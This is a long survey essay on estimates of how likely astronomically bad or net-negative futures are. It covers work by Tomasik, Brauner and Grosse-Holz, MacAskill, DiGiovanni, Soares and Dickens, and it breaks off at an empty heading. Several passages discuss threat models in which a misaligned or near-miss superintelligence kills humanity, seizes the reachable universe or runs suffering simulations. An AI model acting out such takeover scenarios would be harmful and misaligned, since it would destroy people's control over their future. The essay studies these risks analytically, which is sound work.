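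Stafforini thinks an uncontrolled AGI would probably produce no suffering at all, while a human-controlled one would produce some suffering and much more happiness, so he isn't arguing against human control. In an invented example, an uncontrolled AGI creates no sentient beings, and a controlled one creates 1 unit of suffering and 100 of happiness. Someone who counts only suffering would prefer the uncontrolled AGI, but Stafforini counts suffering and happiness equally, so he would prefer the controlled one by 99 units.

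He similarly gives a 35% probability to the claim that the effective-altruism movement reduces suffering in the far future, because he thinks its main effect is to make a populated future more likely. He expects the movement to cause more suffering overall, "but even more happiness".

The 5% estimate depends on what kinds of machine can suffer. Tomasik's worry about suffering subroutines rests on the theory that something suffers roughly to the degree that people decide to care about it. Stafforini rejects this theory, but that does not show that an AGI would cause no suffering. Even if there is an objective fact about what suffers, the AGI's worker programs or simulations of animals could suffer.

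### The argument from what future agents want

Other writers give longer versions of Stafforini's argument for the 10%. Its premises are roughly these:

- Agents with advanced technology will shape the future according to what they want.
- Few of them will want suffering for its own sake, and many will want happiness, at least for themselves and often for others.
- As they become more powerful, it will cost them less to avoid suffering that they do not want.

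If all this is true, a net-negative future is unlikely and a near-worst one is very unlikely. Astronomical suffering could still be likely, since it requires only a tiny unhappy minority of a vast population.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, develop the argument in most detail. They ask whether preventing human extinction would make the long-run future better, and begin by imagining today's world spread across space. Most people seem glad to be alive, most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and the lives of wild animals are hard to judge but may be bad on the whole. In their model, total welfare is positive if an animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals more weight. An animal with a millionth of a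 human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, and such animals are very numerous.

Because this result is so fragile, Brauner and Grosse-Holz turn to what future agents will want. Those agents' wishes for the world could match the wishes people today would have after long reflection, be unrelated to them, or be exactly opposed. So many goals are possible that agents whose values had drifted, or an AI whose makers had lost control of it, would almost certainly have unrelated ones. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would not be opposed to people being happy.

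Unrelated goals can still be disastrous for anyone in the way, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz give slavery and factory farming as examples. Powerful agents might also create vast numbers of sentient "tools", such as digital workers, without caring how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't know whether such minds would be happy or miserable by default. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals, because a deadly injury can reduce an animal's number of descendants by more than any single meal can increase it. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

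Their main reason for optimism is that intended happiness could far outweigh unintended suffering. A digital worker's makers design it to work, so its feelings are incidental. Someone who wanted to create happiness could design minds for nothing else and might get far more feeling out of the same resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilization has 100 units of resources:

- It spends 50 units on digital workers, which produce 1 unit of suffering for each unit of resources, or 50 in total.
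- Altruists spend 1 unit on minds designed for bliss, which produces 1,000 units of happiness.
- Sadists spend a fortieth of a unit on minds designed for agony, which produces 25 units of suffering.

Happiness outweighs suffering by 1,000 units to 75, even though half the civilization's resources go into miserable workers. The result depends heavily on how much more efficient the purpose-built minds are. If they produced only 50 units of feeling per unit of resources, the civilization would contain 50 units of happiness and just over 51 of suffering.

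Brauner and Grosse-Holz think altruists would outspend sadists by a wide margin, because people's wishes for others are mostly kind, though they admit this is hard to quantify. They also doubt that digital workers would need to suffer much. Even if suffering helped the workers do their jobs, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their makers could avoid most of it and keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern for the workers would prevent much of the suffering.

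### A good average without a probability

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give no probability of a net-negative future. They conclude that space colonization has positive expected value on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority" of moral views that judge the world by the welfare of sentient beings. In a footnote, they explain that this need not mean most futures will be good. They expect the good futures to be very good because agents in them deliberately create what is valuable. In the bad futures, they expect most resources to go to things that are neither good nor bad.

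One of their own examples shows how much difference this makes. They use made-up numbers in which there is a 50% chance that good agents control the future and a 50% chance that indifferent agents do. For someone who values creating happiness as well as preventing suffering, the good agents' future is worth 100 and the indifferent agents' future is worth −5. The average is:

(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −5) = 47.5.

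So a person could hold this optimistic view and still put the probability of a net-negative future at 50%. In the same example, someone focused on preventing suffering values the two futures at −10 and −100, and so considers a net-negative future certain.

They made up these numbers to test another hopeful argument, that humanity should survive because wiser descendants could always decide against colonizing space. They give this argument little weight because the agents most likely to hold back for moral reasons are those who would have colonized space fairly humanely, while indifferent or malicious agents would go ahead anyway.

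80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, comes closer to giving a probability in its page on s-risks. It says it doesn't know how likely they are, and that the answer depends largely on how they are defined. It thinks the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if it contains many more individuals. But it guesses that the chance of outcomes worse than human extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction".

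That judgment is about net-negative futures and has no number attached, so a reader who puts extinction at 10% could take "much lower" to mean 1% or 0.01%. The organization mentions two possible reasons for a low estimate: people would have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also says the likelihood is hard to know because so few people study the question (fewer than 50, by its count). Its guess is compatible with Daniel's claim that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, because an s-risk in Daniel's sense need not be worse than extinction.

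### MacAskill and futures that fall short

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at more than 80%. If it survives, he expects a future "less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures". He calls these figures "close to my views". Neither is an estimate of s-risk, though a reader could easily mistake them for one.

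The 10% is an average on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. It says very little about how often the future falls below zero. For example, one person might be sure of a future worth 0.08. Another might give a 15% chance to a future worth 1, a 65% chance to one worth nothing and a 20% chance to one worth −0.35. Both expect 0.08 on average:

(0.15 × 1) + (0.65 × 0) + (0.20 × −0.35) = 0.08.

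The first person thinks a net-negative future is impossible, and the second gives it 20%.

MacAskill's pessimism is mainly about missed opportunities. In an essay in the series, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still lose most of its possible value, perhaps because civilization stayed small, or because people misunderstood what makes a life go well or treated digital minds worse than they could have. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. One low factor is enough to make the product low, and with five factors the average is 0.5^5, or about 0.03.

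The toy model cannot show how likely a net-negative future is, because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, and their product is never below zero. In reality, a future's flaws can outweigh what is good about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

MacAskill writes in a footnote that he expects "the creation of bads to be less common than foregone opportunities to produce goods". This is one of his reasons for suspecting that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is "far from certain". His expectation is a weak claim, because if nearly every future misses most of the good it could have had, as he believes, suffering could be very common and still be less common than missed good. He does give suffering extra weight, estimating that bad things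 should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones.

### DiGiovanni's reply

DiGiovanni published a long critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also replied to them, arguing that reducing extinction risk could have negative expected value. DiGiovanni is more cautious. He denies that its expected value is robustly positive, but grants that it is probably positive for someone who cares about a single good, such as happiness, and does not weigh suffering much more heavily. Stafforini closely fits that description.

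Much of DiGiovanni's case is therefore about values. He asks readers to compare a world of very happy people who never suffer with a world in which a much larger group does nothing but suffer and everyone else has a life barely worth living. Suppose the happy world has a billion people with a welfare of +100 each, for a total of 100 billion. In the second world, ten billion people at −100 contribute −1,000 billion, but adding a little over 1.1 trillion people at +1 raises the total above the happy world's. Anyone who adds up happiness and suffering must then call the second world better. DiGiovanni finds this very hard to accept, and takes it as a reason to think that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering that is bad enough.

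He also thinks the future may resemble a milder version of the second world, with astronomically many miserable lives and many more that are neutral or happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz could agree with that forecast, but such a future probably wouldn't be net-negative on their values, as it would be on DiGiovanni's.

Another of his objections applies even to people who give suffering no special weight. Like Althaus and Gloor, he argues that suffering arises more easily than the complex combination of things that many people value, so most futures could contain some suffering and little of real value. This doesn't undermine the view of Stafforini, who is 95% confident that pleasant and unpleasant experience matters most. It is more of a problem for MacAskill. If a typical future contained 3 units of good, compared with 100 in the best future, and suffering counted ten times as much as good,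 0.3 units of suffering would cancel all the good.

DiGiovanni accepts that future agents will probably be more intelligent and have more time to think about ethics, but he doubts that this will make them wary of creating suffering. Species and cultures that thought life was not worth the suffering would have left few descendants, so any civilization that survives is likely to be biased toward more life. Its members might reflect carefully and still approve of a future with much misery in it. Moral progress does not reassure him either. Someone in 1921 who predicted that human-caused suffering would not grow much because people were becoming kinder would have failed to foresee factory farming, and digital minds may be even harder to sympathize with than animals. In his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni adds that getting AI systems to do what humans intend seems neither sufficient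 nor necessary to prevent s-risks.

The two sides come closest to a numerical dispute over a calculation that Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe as "wild guesses". They ask whether humanity's survival could be good even for someone who cares only about suffering, because humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They assume that:

- there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things that people would care about on reflection;
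- if it does, future altruists spend 25% of their resources on relieving suffering there;
- future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite.

Altruists then use about 20% × 25%, or 5%, of these resources to relieve suffering, while sadists use 2.5% to create it, so altruists relieve twice as much suffering as sadists create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because the altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

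DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses for the sake of argument but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, the same method implies that sadists use 10% of the resources to create suffering and altruists use about 4.5% to relieve it, so humanity creates more than twice as much suffering as it relieves. Humanity would relieve more than it creates only if the ratio were above about 20 to 1, and neither side has the evidence to show whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower than that.

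DiGiovanni's reason for the lower ratio is that well-meaning agents might "help" other beings by creating more of them, some of whom would suffer terribly. At either ratio, the calculation counts new suffering only when somebody creates it on purpose, so it leaves out the digital workers, simulations and wild animals that account for most of Tomasik's 72%.

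## Nate Soares's table of outcomes and the estimates offered in reply

Most of the writers discussed so far gave a few figures or only a verbal judgment, but in 2022 Nate Soares published a table of probabilities. At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His essay argues that humanity needs superintelligent AI in the long run, but that building it with anything like current methods would probably be disastrous. His colleague Rob Bensinger edited and expanded the draft, devised many of the categories, and asked Soares how likely each outcome was in four scenarios.

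The seven outcomes describe the whole region of space that Earth's descendants could ever reach:

- **Strong utopia:** the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.
- **Weak utopia:** it loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilizations in which people come much closer to realizing their potential.
- **Pretty good:** it is worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
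- **Conscious meh:** it is worse again, but no worse than empty space, and it contains a lot of experience.
- **Unconscious meh:** it is no worse than empty space and contains little or no experience.
- **Weak dystopia:** it is worse than empty space, but well short of the worst possible.
- **Strong dystopia:** it is about as bad as is physically possible.

The two dystopia categories together cover net-negative futures, and strong dystopia alone covers near-worst ones. No category corresponds to astronomical suffering, which could occur even in a "pretty good" future.

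The categories also depend on the values of whoever fills in the grid. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whose values to use and was told to use their own.

The four scenarios are:

- People solve the problem of aiming artificial superintelligence (ASI) at what they would ideally want.
- Humans carry on forever without advanced AI or any radical boost to their own intelligence.
- A random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over.
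- Humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

Soares gives strong dystopia a probability of about zero in all four. His figures for weak dystopia vary more:

| Scenario | Weak dystopia | Strong dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 5 in 92, or about 5% | under 0.5% |
| Humans without superintelligence | 1 in 33, or about 3% | under 0.5% |

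Soares writes the "under 0.5%" entries as "~0", meaning above zero but below half a percent. He calls the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer. Like Tomasik, he publishes them because numbers are more informative than words such as "unlikely".

Each probability is conditional on a scenario, and the table doesn't give the chances of the scenarios themselves. Soares considers the third row unrealistic because he sees no plausible way for humanity to avoid ever building superintelligence. For someone who expects misaligned AI, as he does by default, the first row matters most, and it puts the chance of a net-negative future below 1%.

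### Where the 3% comes from

About nine-tenths of the 3% comes from Soares's estimates about aliens rather than about human nature. He thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose control of their region of space, with a 50% chance that evolved aliens displace them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. He gives humans a 20% chance of staying in charge.

If humans stay in charge, his odds for the seven outcomes, from strong utopia down, are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0. These add up to 73, so the probability of strong utopia is 10 in 73, or about 14%. Weak utopia has a probability of about 68%, and weak dystopia about 1.4%.

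| Who ends up in control | Probability | Weak dystopia in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved aliens | 50% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Misaligned AI built by aliens | 30% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Humans | 20% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.0% |

Giving the alien-built AI 0.5%, the highest value that "~0" allows, would raise the total only to about 3.1%. Bensinger rounded the combined odds to 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : ~0, which add up to 33.

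The result depends heavily on whether aliens exist and would get here. Soares argues that aliens probably exist because humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life were very rare, humans could have evolved at any time the chemistry allowed. If it were common, expanding civilizations would eventually claim all the resources, and new species could arise only before then. He guesses that humanity arrived within about a billion years of the earliest feasible date and treats this as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life evolves easily.

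He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. This is roughly consistent with his estimates of 30% for alien-built AI and 50% for aliens who avoid destroying themselves this way, since a third of the 80% total is about 27%.

Tomasik's table assigns 67% to the view that complex life is very rare, so he would probably choose different weights. If the chance of displacement were 20% instead of 80%, split between aliens and their AIs in the same proportion, the probability of weak dystopia would fall from 3.0% to about 1.8%, most of which would then come from humans.

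Soares has two reasons for expecting humans to do fairly well if nobody displaces them. First, as long as groups can leave and settle elsewhere, they can escape a failing society and try other ways of organizing one. He admits that without this freedom, humans would have a big chance of getting stuck in a bad state. Second, he suspects that terrible civilizations will tend not to spread far, because suppressing debate and new ideas usually holds back science and technology too.

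His 1.4% chance of dystopia is for a scenario in which humans never develop advanced AI, so there would be far fewer digital workers and no superintelligence running simulations. Those are the routes to suffering that worry Tomasik most, and the chance of dystopia could be much higher with them.

### Why misaligned AI gets almost zero

Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and then turn the reachable universe into something dull, such as tiny molecular shapes that satisfy whatever goal the AI ended up with. He also thinks consciousness is rare among capable minds, so he would put most such futures under "unconscious meh".

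Soares gives aliens a higher figure than AI because he expects them to have more in common with humans. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants over many generations, whereas AI developers select systems for being good at tasks they choose. A species must also usually go through a long social history before it can build spaceships. Soares thinks evolution is more likely to produce creatures that feel, care about feelings, and have goals that overlap with human ones.

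An alien species that cares about conscious experience might create wonderful lives or, if it is cruel, terrible ones, while an AI that cares about molecular shapes has no reason to aim for either. Soares therefore allows that a random alien's universe might be worse on average than a misaligned AI's. He guesses that it would be better and that sentient sadists are fairly rare, but he points out that humans, the only known example, are capable of sadism.

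Soares's argument is mainly about what the AI would want, while Tomasik worries about suffering the AI does not want. Soares's near-zero figure also requires that any worker programs or simulations the AI runs rarely feel anything, or at least do not suffer on balance.

The grid compares outcomes with empty space, so even a little suffering can make a nearly lifeless universe a dystopia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI turns 99.99% of the matter it reaches into lifeless shapes and uses the other 0.01% to run programs that suffer. The lifeless part is worth nothing, so it cannot offset the suffering, and the whole is slightly worse than empty space. By the strict definition this is a weak dystopia, although many people would classify such a universe as "unconscious meh". A mostly happy civilization with the same total suffering would count as good. Small amounts of by-product suffering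 therefore matter far more to the misaligned-AI figure than to the others.

### The 30% reply

A LessWrong commenter was surprised by Soares's confidence and offered these figures for misaligned AI:

| Outcome | Soares | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious meh | no separate argument | 10% |
| Weak dystopia | under 0.5% | 30% |
| Unconscious meh | most of the probability | 60% |

The commenter's 30% is at least sixty times Soares's figure, even after the commenter adjusted it towards other people's views. The commenter's three figures add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for strong dystopia. The two therefore disagree about how likely futures worse than nothing are, but both treat the very worst ones as negligibly likely.

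The commenter's main reason is that developers train AI on many targets that mean something to humans but aren't what humans really value, such as "learn to predict humans". The other reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a stand-in for a goal to stop matching the goal when someone pursues the stand-in hard enough. An AI trained this way might, for instance, end up with the goal of filling the universe with humanlike behaviour. It could do this by running vast numbers of humanlike minds, whether or not they were miserable.

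In reply, another participant doubted that developers would keep using such targets until AGI, and argued that even if they did, the result would probably bear little resemblance to anything people care about. Far more of the arrangements of matter related in some way to what an AI learns by predicting humans are unconscious than conscious. A complete, working, conscious mind is complicated, so an AI would be unlikely to want one unless its training had specified a great deal correctly. The participant added that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would also be excellent at predicting humans if it had information about them, so skill at prediction does not show what an AI wants.

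The last point is good, because an actor can imitate a miser without becoming one. The argument from counting arrangements is weaker, because training may heavily favour some goals over others, and neither participant had evidence about which. It would settle the matter if the goal that training produced were a random draw from everything vaguely related to human behaviour. The reply also leaves out by-product suffering.

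The commenter did not give a chance of misaligned AI, which is needed to turn the 30% into a probability for the future as a whole. Someone who put that chance at 50% would get 15% for weak dystopia by this route, compared with less than 0.25% using Soares's figure. The commenter's number could also change Soares's calculation for humans without superintelligence. If a misaligned AI built by aliens had a 30% chance of producing a weak dystopia, it would contribute 30% × 30%, or 9%, and raise the total from 3% to about 12%. This assumes that aliens would train their AIs on something like themselves and that they could suffer.

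### Near misses

The 30% estimate is based on a scenario in which an AI has learned something about humans but not enough. Tomasik has similarly argued that a slightly misaligned AI could cause far more suffering than a completely misaligned one.

A paperclip maximizer would cause suffering only as a by-product. An AI that fully shares human values would create many minds but would take care that they were happy, or at least that they did not suffer terribly. An AI between these two has learned that there should be people, relationships and experiences, but has got something important wrong. For example, it might value keeping people alive but give no weight to how they feel. It would then fill space with minds that can suffer, and might repeat its mistake in every one of them.

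Suffering could be modest when alignment fails completely, rise as developers get closer to success, and fall only when they get nearly everything right. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a weak dystopia is 0.5% with a completely misaligned AI, 30% with a near miss, and zero with an aligned one.

| State of alignment research | Completely misaligned | Near miss | Aligned | Weak dystopia |
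|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Some progress | 60% | 20% | 20% | 6.3% |
| Great progress | 10% | 10% | 80% | 3.05% |

Moving from the first row to the second doubles the chance of an aligned AI, from 10% to 20%, and nearly doubles the chance of a weak dystopia. People who value happiness and suffering equally might still welcome the change, but someone who cares only about reducing suffering might not. This argument fits with Tomasik's view, which is nearly undecided about human control of AGI, since a failed attempt at control is one way to get a near miss.

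The most extreme near miss is a sign error, in which developers give the AI an accurate description of what people value, but a mistake makes it minimize that value instead of maximizing it. In a LessWrong thread about preventing "AI hell", one participant argued that a strong dystopia would require that alignment succeeds to an extreme degree, the design does not protect against sign errors, and the sign flips. The participant called literal worst-case hell "negligible" but gave no numbers. As an illustration, chances of 10%, 10% and 1% would give a combined probability of 0.01%.

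The same participant also thought weak dystopias unlikely, because most goals taken to an extreme would not keep humans around for long. A misaligned AI might simulate people to learn about them, but probably not with much of its computing power and not forever. And a rival AI that threatened to torture simulated humans would gain nothing if an aligned AI had a policy of not giving in to threats. This last argument works only if the rival knows about the policy, believes it and wants something other than the suffering.

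The participant agreed with part of the near-miss argument, namely that weak dystopia becomes more likely as alignment progresses, especially if developers succeed in making an AI care about humans specifically and the AI then goes wrong by pursuing that goal to an extreme. But the participant saw further progress on alignment as roughly the way to avoid such outcomes. In the example above, that means getting from the second row to the third, which offers little reassurance to someone who expects progress to stop at the second.

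A partly aligned AI could also be fairly harmless. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers AIs that control the future and could keep humanity alive using a tiny share of their resources. They might do so if they cared even slightly about humanity's interests, much as people probably would not want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out. Training on human writing might plausibly give them that much concern. Humans would lose most of the future but could still flourish with whatever the AIs left them.

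This argument starts from the same premise as the 30% estimate, that training on human data leaves some trace of human values in the AI, but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Even slight concern for what humans want may be enough to protect them, while even a slight taste for humanlike things could be disastrous if the AI doesn't care how they feel. An AI could also have both, and treat the surviving humans kindly while running simulations of others in misery.

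### Figures that are not forecasts

Several numbers in the "AI hell" thread are easy to mistake for probabilities of s-risk. One participant reported being willing to accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, though the ratio changed a great deal from one imagined case to another. It measures how bad suffering is to that person. By that ratio, the participant would refuse a gamble between equally long periods of extreme bliss and extreme suffering unless the chance of suffering was below about 1 in 300 million.

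The participant who discussed sign errors was far more willing to gamble, and might accept a 10% chance of strong dystopia for a 90% chance of strong utopia, but not a 50% chance of each. In a simple expected-value calculation, accepting the first bet means treating the dystopia as at most nine times as bad as the utopia is good. Neither person was predicting how likely these futures were.

The two participants also seem to have had different events in mind. When the second participant dismissed worst-case hell, the other objected that this was a weak claim, since the outcomes worth worrying about start at a much smaller scale. The second participant replied that most AIs would not want to turn even 0.01% of the reachable universe into a deliberate hell, which addresses only deliberate suffering.

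Another LessWrong writer, who used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, later objected to the idea of such a number. The writer divides AI doom into seven layers, some milder than death and some worse, so a listener who heard only "12%" could not tell which layers it covered. The outermost layer is the uselessness people might feel if machines did everything better, including friendship. In the scenario the writer considers most likely, the human population shrinks because of low birth rates and wars fought with autonomous weapons, while machine labour becomes cheaper than people.

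The same writer offers a choice between two buttons:

- The first stands for a 30-year pause in AI development. It carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and ends industrial civilization for good.
- The second stands for building advanced AI. It carries a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and then fills the universe with a civilization 70% as valuable as the one humans would have built.

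The writer thinks the second button is clearly better. If the best future is worth 1 and a permanently pre-industrial Earth is worth roughly 0, the first button is worth 0.85. The second is worth 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.70), or 0.97.

But this choice includes no future that is worse than nothing. Suppose part of the second button's 90% chance of success were instead a chance of a dystopia as bad as the best future is good. Each percentage point moved would lower the button's value by 0.02, so the two buttons would be equal at a 6% chance of dystopia. If the dystopia were ten times as bad, they would be equal at about 1.1%. With Soares's figure for misaligned AI, the second button would still be the better choice in both cases. If the commenter's 30% is applied to the 10% of cases in which AI kills everyone, the chance of dystopia would be 3%. The second button would then be better with the milder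 dystopia but worse with the one ten times as bad.

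## Estimates built by combining scenarios

Soares reached his 3% by adding up the chances of dystopia under three possible rulers of humanity's region of space, and Tomasik weighed human against alien colonizers in a similar way. A few people have built larger models using the same approach, listing possible kinds of future, giving each one a probability and a value, and adding up the results.

### The inputs of Dickens's model

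*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016) presents a spreadsheet Michael Dickens built to decide where to donate. It compares giving cash to poor people, campaigning for animals and funding research on AI safety. Dickens found that the far-future effects outweighed the direct ones even for cash transfers, so his results depended heavily on how likely various futures were and how good or bad they would be.

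Two of his futures have unusual names. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible for the energy it uses, and dolorium is matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. The researcher Carl Shulman quoted these inputs in a comment on Dickens's post:

| Future | Probability | Value, where a wealthy human's life counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization stays on Earth | 20% | not quoted |
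| Biological beings fill the universe | 40% | not quoted |
| Computer emulations of human minds | 30% | 1 each |
| Hedonium | 5% | 1,000 for the energy a human brain uses |
| Dolorium | 1% | −1,000 for the same energy |
| Factory farming continues | 30% | not quoted |
| Colonists spread wild-animal suffering | 40% | −0.04 for each insect |

The first five rows add up to 96%, and the last two describe what might happen in some of those scenarios. No row covers extinction, so the percentages apply only if civilization survives.

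To get an expected value, Dickens multiplies three things for each future and adds the products:

expected value = sum of (probability × number of beings × value per being).

The unlikely futures can easily dominate this sum. Suppose, to simplify, that the emulation, hedonium and dolorium futures all use the same amount of energy, and that an emulation uses as much as a human brain. For each brain's worth of energy, they contribute:

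- emulations: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3
- hedonium: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- dolorium: 0.01 × −1,000 = −10

Emulations are six times as likely as hedonium, which has a 5% probability, but contribute less than a hundredth as much. In Dickens's own tests, the ranking of interventions also depended on an assumption about hedonium. With his original inputs, animal advocacy came out about twice as good as AI safety research. When he dropped the assumption that advocacy makes hedonium more likely, AI safety research came out about three times as good as The Humane League, an animal charity.

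Dickens did not calculate a probability of astronomical suffering, and his inputs allow only a rough estimate. Shulman read the 30% for factory farming as unconditional. Suppose the 40% for wild-animal suffering is unconditional too, and both kinds of suffering occur only if biological beings colonize space, which Dickens gave a 40% probability. The combined probability of the two is then at most 40%, and dolorium adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 41%. If both percentages instead assume biological colonization, the probability is 16% (40% × 40%) for wild-animal suffering and 12% (40% × 30%) for factory farming. The total, including dolorium, is then between 17% and 29%, depending on how likely the two are to occur together.

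Even a figure of 41% would leave out Tomasik's main worry, which is emulations or digital workers that suffer. The model has no separate row for them because it assigns emulations the same value as wealthy humans.

### Shulman's objections

Shulman thought many of the inputs were wrong, and Dickens accepted most of his criticisms. The most important one for s-risks concerns dolorium, which Dickens had made a fifth as likely as hedonium. Shulman asked what people would tell a pollster who asked whether to create as much suffering or as much happiness as possible. Dickens agreed that a fifth was too high and changed it to a fiftieth. If he left hedonium at 5%, dolorium fell from 1% to 0.1%, and its contribution to the simplified sum above fell from −10 to −1.

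Dickens lowered the figure no further because someone might build a malevolent AI. This could happen through a sign error, or an AI built for something like conquering other nations could end up with goals that favour dolorium. He called both possibilities "pretty remote".

Shulman also objected to the 40% probability of a universe full of biological beings, because nearly all the energy in that future goes unused. Like Tomasik, he expected colonists to use some of it for computing, and even a tiny fraction would power enough machine minds to outnumber the humans and animals in the model. So a future with some biological life and far more machine life seemed much more likely to him than one with biological life alone, but the spreadsheet had no row for it. Dickens conceded the point.

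Adding the missing row could make the forecast better or worse. Shulman expected digital minds to live much better than wealthy humans do today, without illness or hunger and with reliably good moods. He argued that brutal competition would soon replace humanlike emulations with something else, and that without such competition the emulations' own wishes would shape their world. Someone who shares Tomasik's view of worker programs would expect suffering in that row instead.

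The model included only bad outcomes for animals. Shulman called its 30% chance of galaxies full of factory farms "bizarrely high", because people with that level of technology could get the same food and taste far more cheaply without the animals. Dickens also gave no probability to large numbers of happy pets, or to wild ecosystems redesigned to contain more pleasure and less pain.

Another objection was that the model contradicted itself. Each insect in the model counts for 0.04 units, and Shulman estimated from neuron counts that a human brain's worth of neurons would make about a million insects. Together those insects would count for 40,000 units, forty times as much as the same quantity of hedonium or dolorium, which is impossible if hedonium and dolorium are the most efficient arrangements of matter. Dickens agreed that this was a mistake. He had entered ranges for many of his inputs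 but not for the values per being, so readers could not have told from the results that one of the most influential numbers might be wrong by a factor of forty or more.

Shulman also questioned whether teaching people to care about small minds would make dolorium less likely. If someone wanted to create as much suffering as possible, knowing that small minds can suffer would help them do it more efficiently.

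Dickens found another error himself. He had reported that persuading AI researchers to care about animals looked better than anything else, at about 100,000 times the direct effects of cash transfers. In June 2016 he added a note that an arithmetic error had thrown the estimate off by several orders of magnitude, and that this option now looked slightly worse than AI safety research. Verbal judgments can contain errors just as large, but they are much harder to find.

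### Why the results cannot be read as forecasts

Dickens does not take his expected values at face value. He begins with a belief about how effective a typical project is, and then moves towards the estimate for a particular project, moving less if that estimate is uncertain. In a simplified version, the weight on the estimate is:

s² ÷ (s² + e²),

where s is how much projects differ from one another and e is how uncertain the estimate is, both in powers of ten. Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit and s is 0.5, the value Dickens often uses. The two estimates here are invented:

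- One project looks worth a million units, or 10^6, with an e of 1. The weight is 0.2, so the adjusted value is 10^1.2, or about 16.
- Another looks worth 10,000 units, or 10^4, with an e of 0.25. The weight is 0.8, so the adjusted value is 10^3.2, or about 1,600.

The project that looked worse by a factor of a hundred is now better by the same factor. The ranking also reversed in Dickens's results, where the raw estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times that for animal advocacy, but the adjusted estimate was half that for animal advocacy.

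A commenter objected that the model ignored extinction, since even a small yearly risk adds up over billions of years. Dickens replied that the risk should fall as civilization spreads to more planets. He added that a 90% chance of extinction within ten billion years would hardly change the rankings, because cutting the value of the future from 10^55 to 10^54 makes little difference after the adjustment. That may be reasonable for choosing between charities, but a factor of ten matters a great deal when estimating how likely a terrible future is. The rankings don't help with that estimate, because Dickens guessed the probabilities of the futures and used them as inputs.

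### Disappointing futures

Four years later, Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, gave a simpler set of odds for how the long-term future might go:

- a "fast" existential catastrophe: 1 in 2
- civilization lasts a long time but is net-negative or only weakly positive: 1 in 3
- civilization does something fairly good, but much less good than it could: 1 in 6
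- civilization achieves its potential: 1 in 50

These add up to 102%, which he left uncorrected to avoid suggesting too much precision. If no fast catastrophe happens, the probability of a net-negative or weakly positive future is 33.3 out of 52, or 64%.

This category combines futures that are worse than nothing with futures that are slightly better, so the probability of a net-negative future could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 3, leaving aside any that begin with a fast catastrophe. In Dickens's main example, about 10 billion people live on Earth indefinitely, all of them wealthy by today's standards, but wild animals suffer so much that sentient life as a whole contains more suffering than happiness. Such a future would be net-negative but might be too small to be an s-risk. Dickens doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, although he suspects most people would predict something like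 it.

He argues that such futures are more plausible than his friends believe. People have mostly become better off through trades that benefit both sides, and animals have nothing to trade. People also often fail to act on their values when it is inconvenient. He cites a 2015 poll in which 32% of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, at a time when about 5% were vegetarian. These are good reasons to doubt that people will help wild animals, but weaker evidence about whether colonists would take animals to other planets, since spreading an ecosystem would take effort.

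The essay also lists Dickens's 40% probability of "net suffering" from colonization alongside Tomasik's 72% and Stafforini's original 1%. Tomasik and Stafforini meant different things by the phrase, so the three numbers are not directly comparable. Dickens says he no longer entirely agrees with his answers, which he gave three years earlier.

Dickens also polled a Facebook group for effective altruists and got 12 responses. On average, the respondents gave a 19% chance that humanity achieves its potential and a 39% chance that it survives without a dystopia but falls short. The remaining 42% covers extinction and dystopia together, so the poll has no separate figure for very bad futures. Answers to every question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more.

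### Other explicit models

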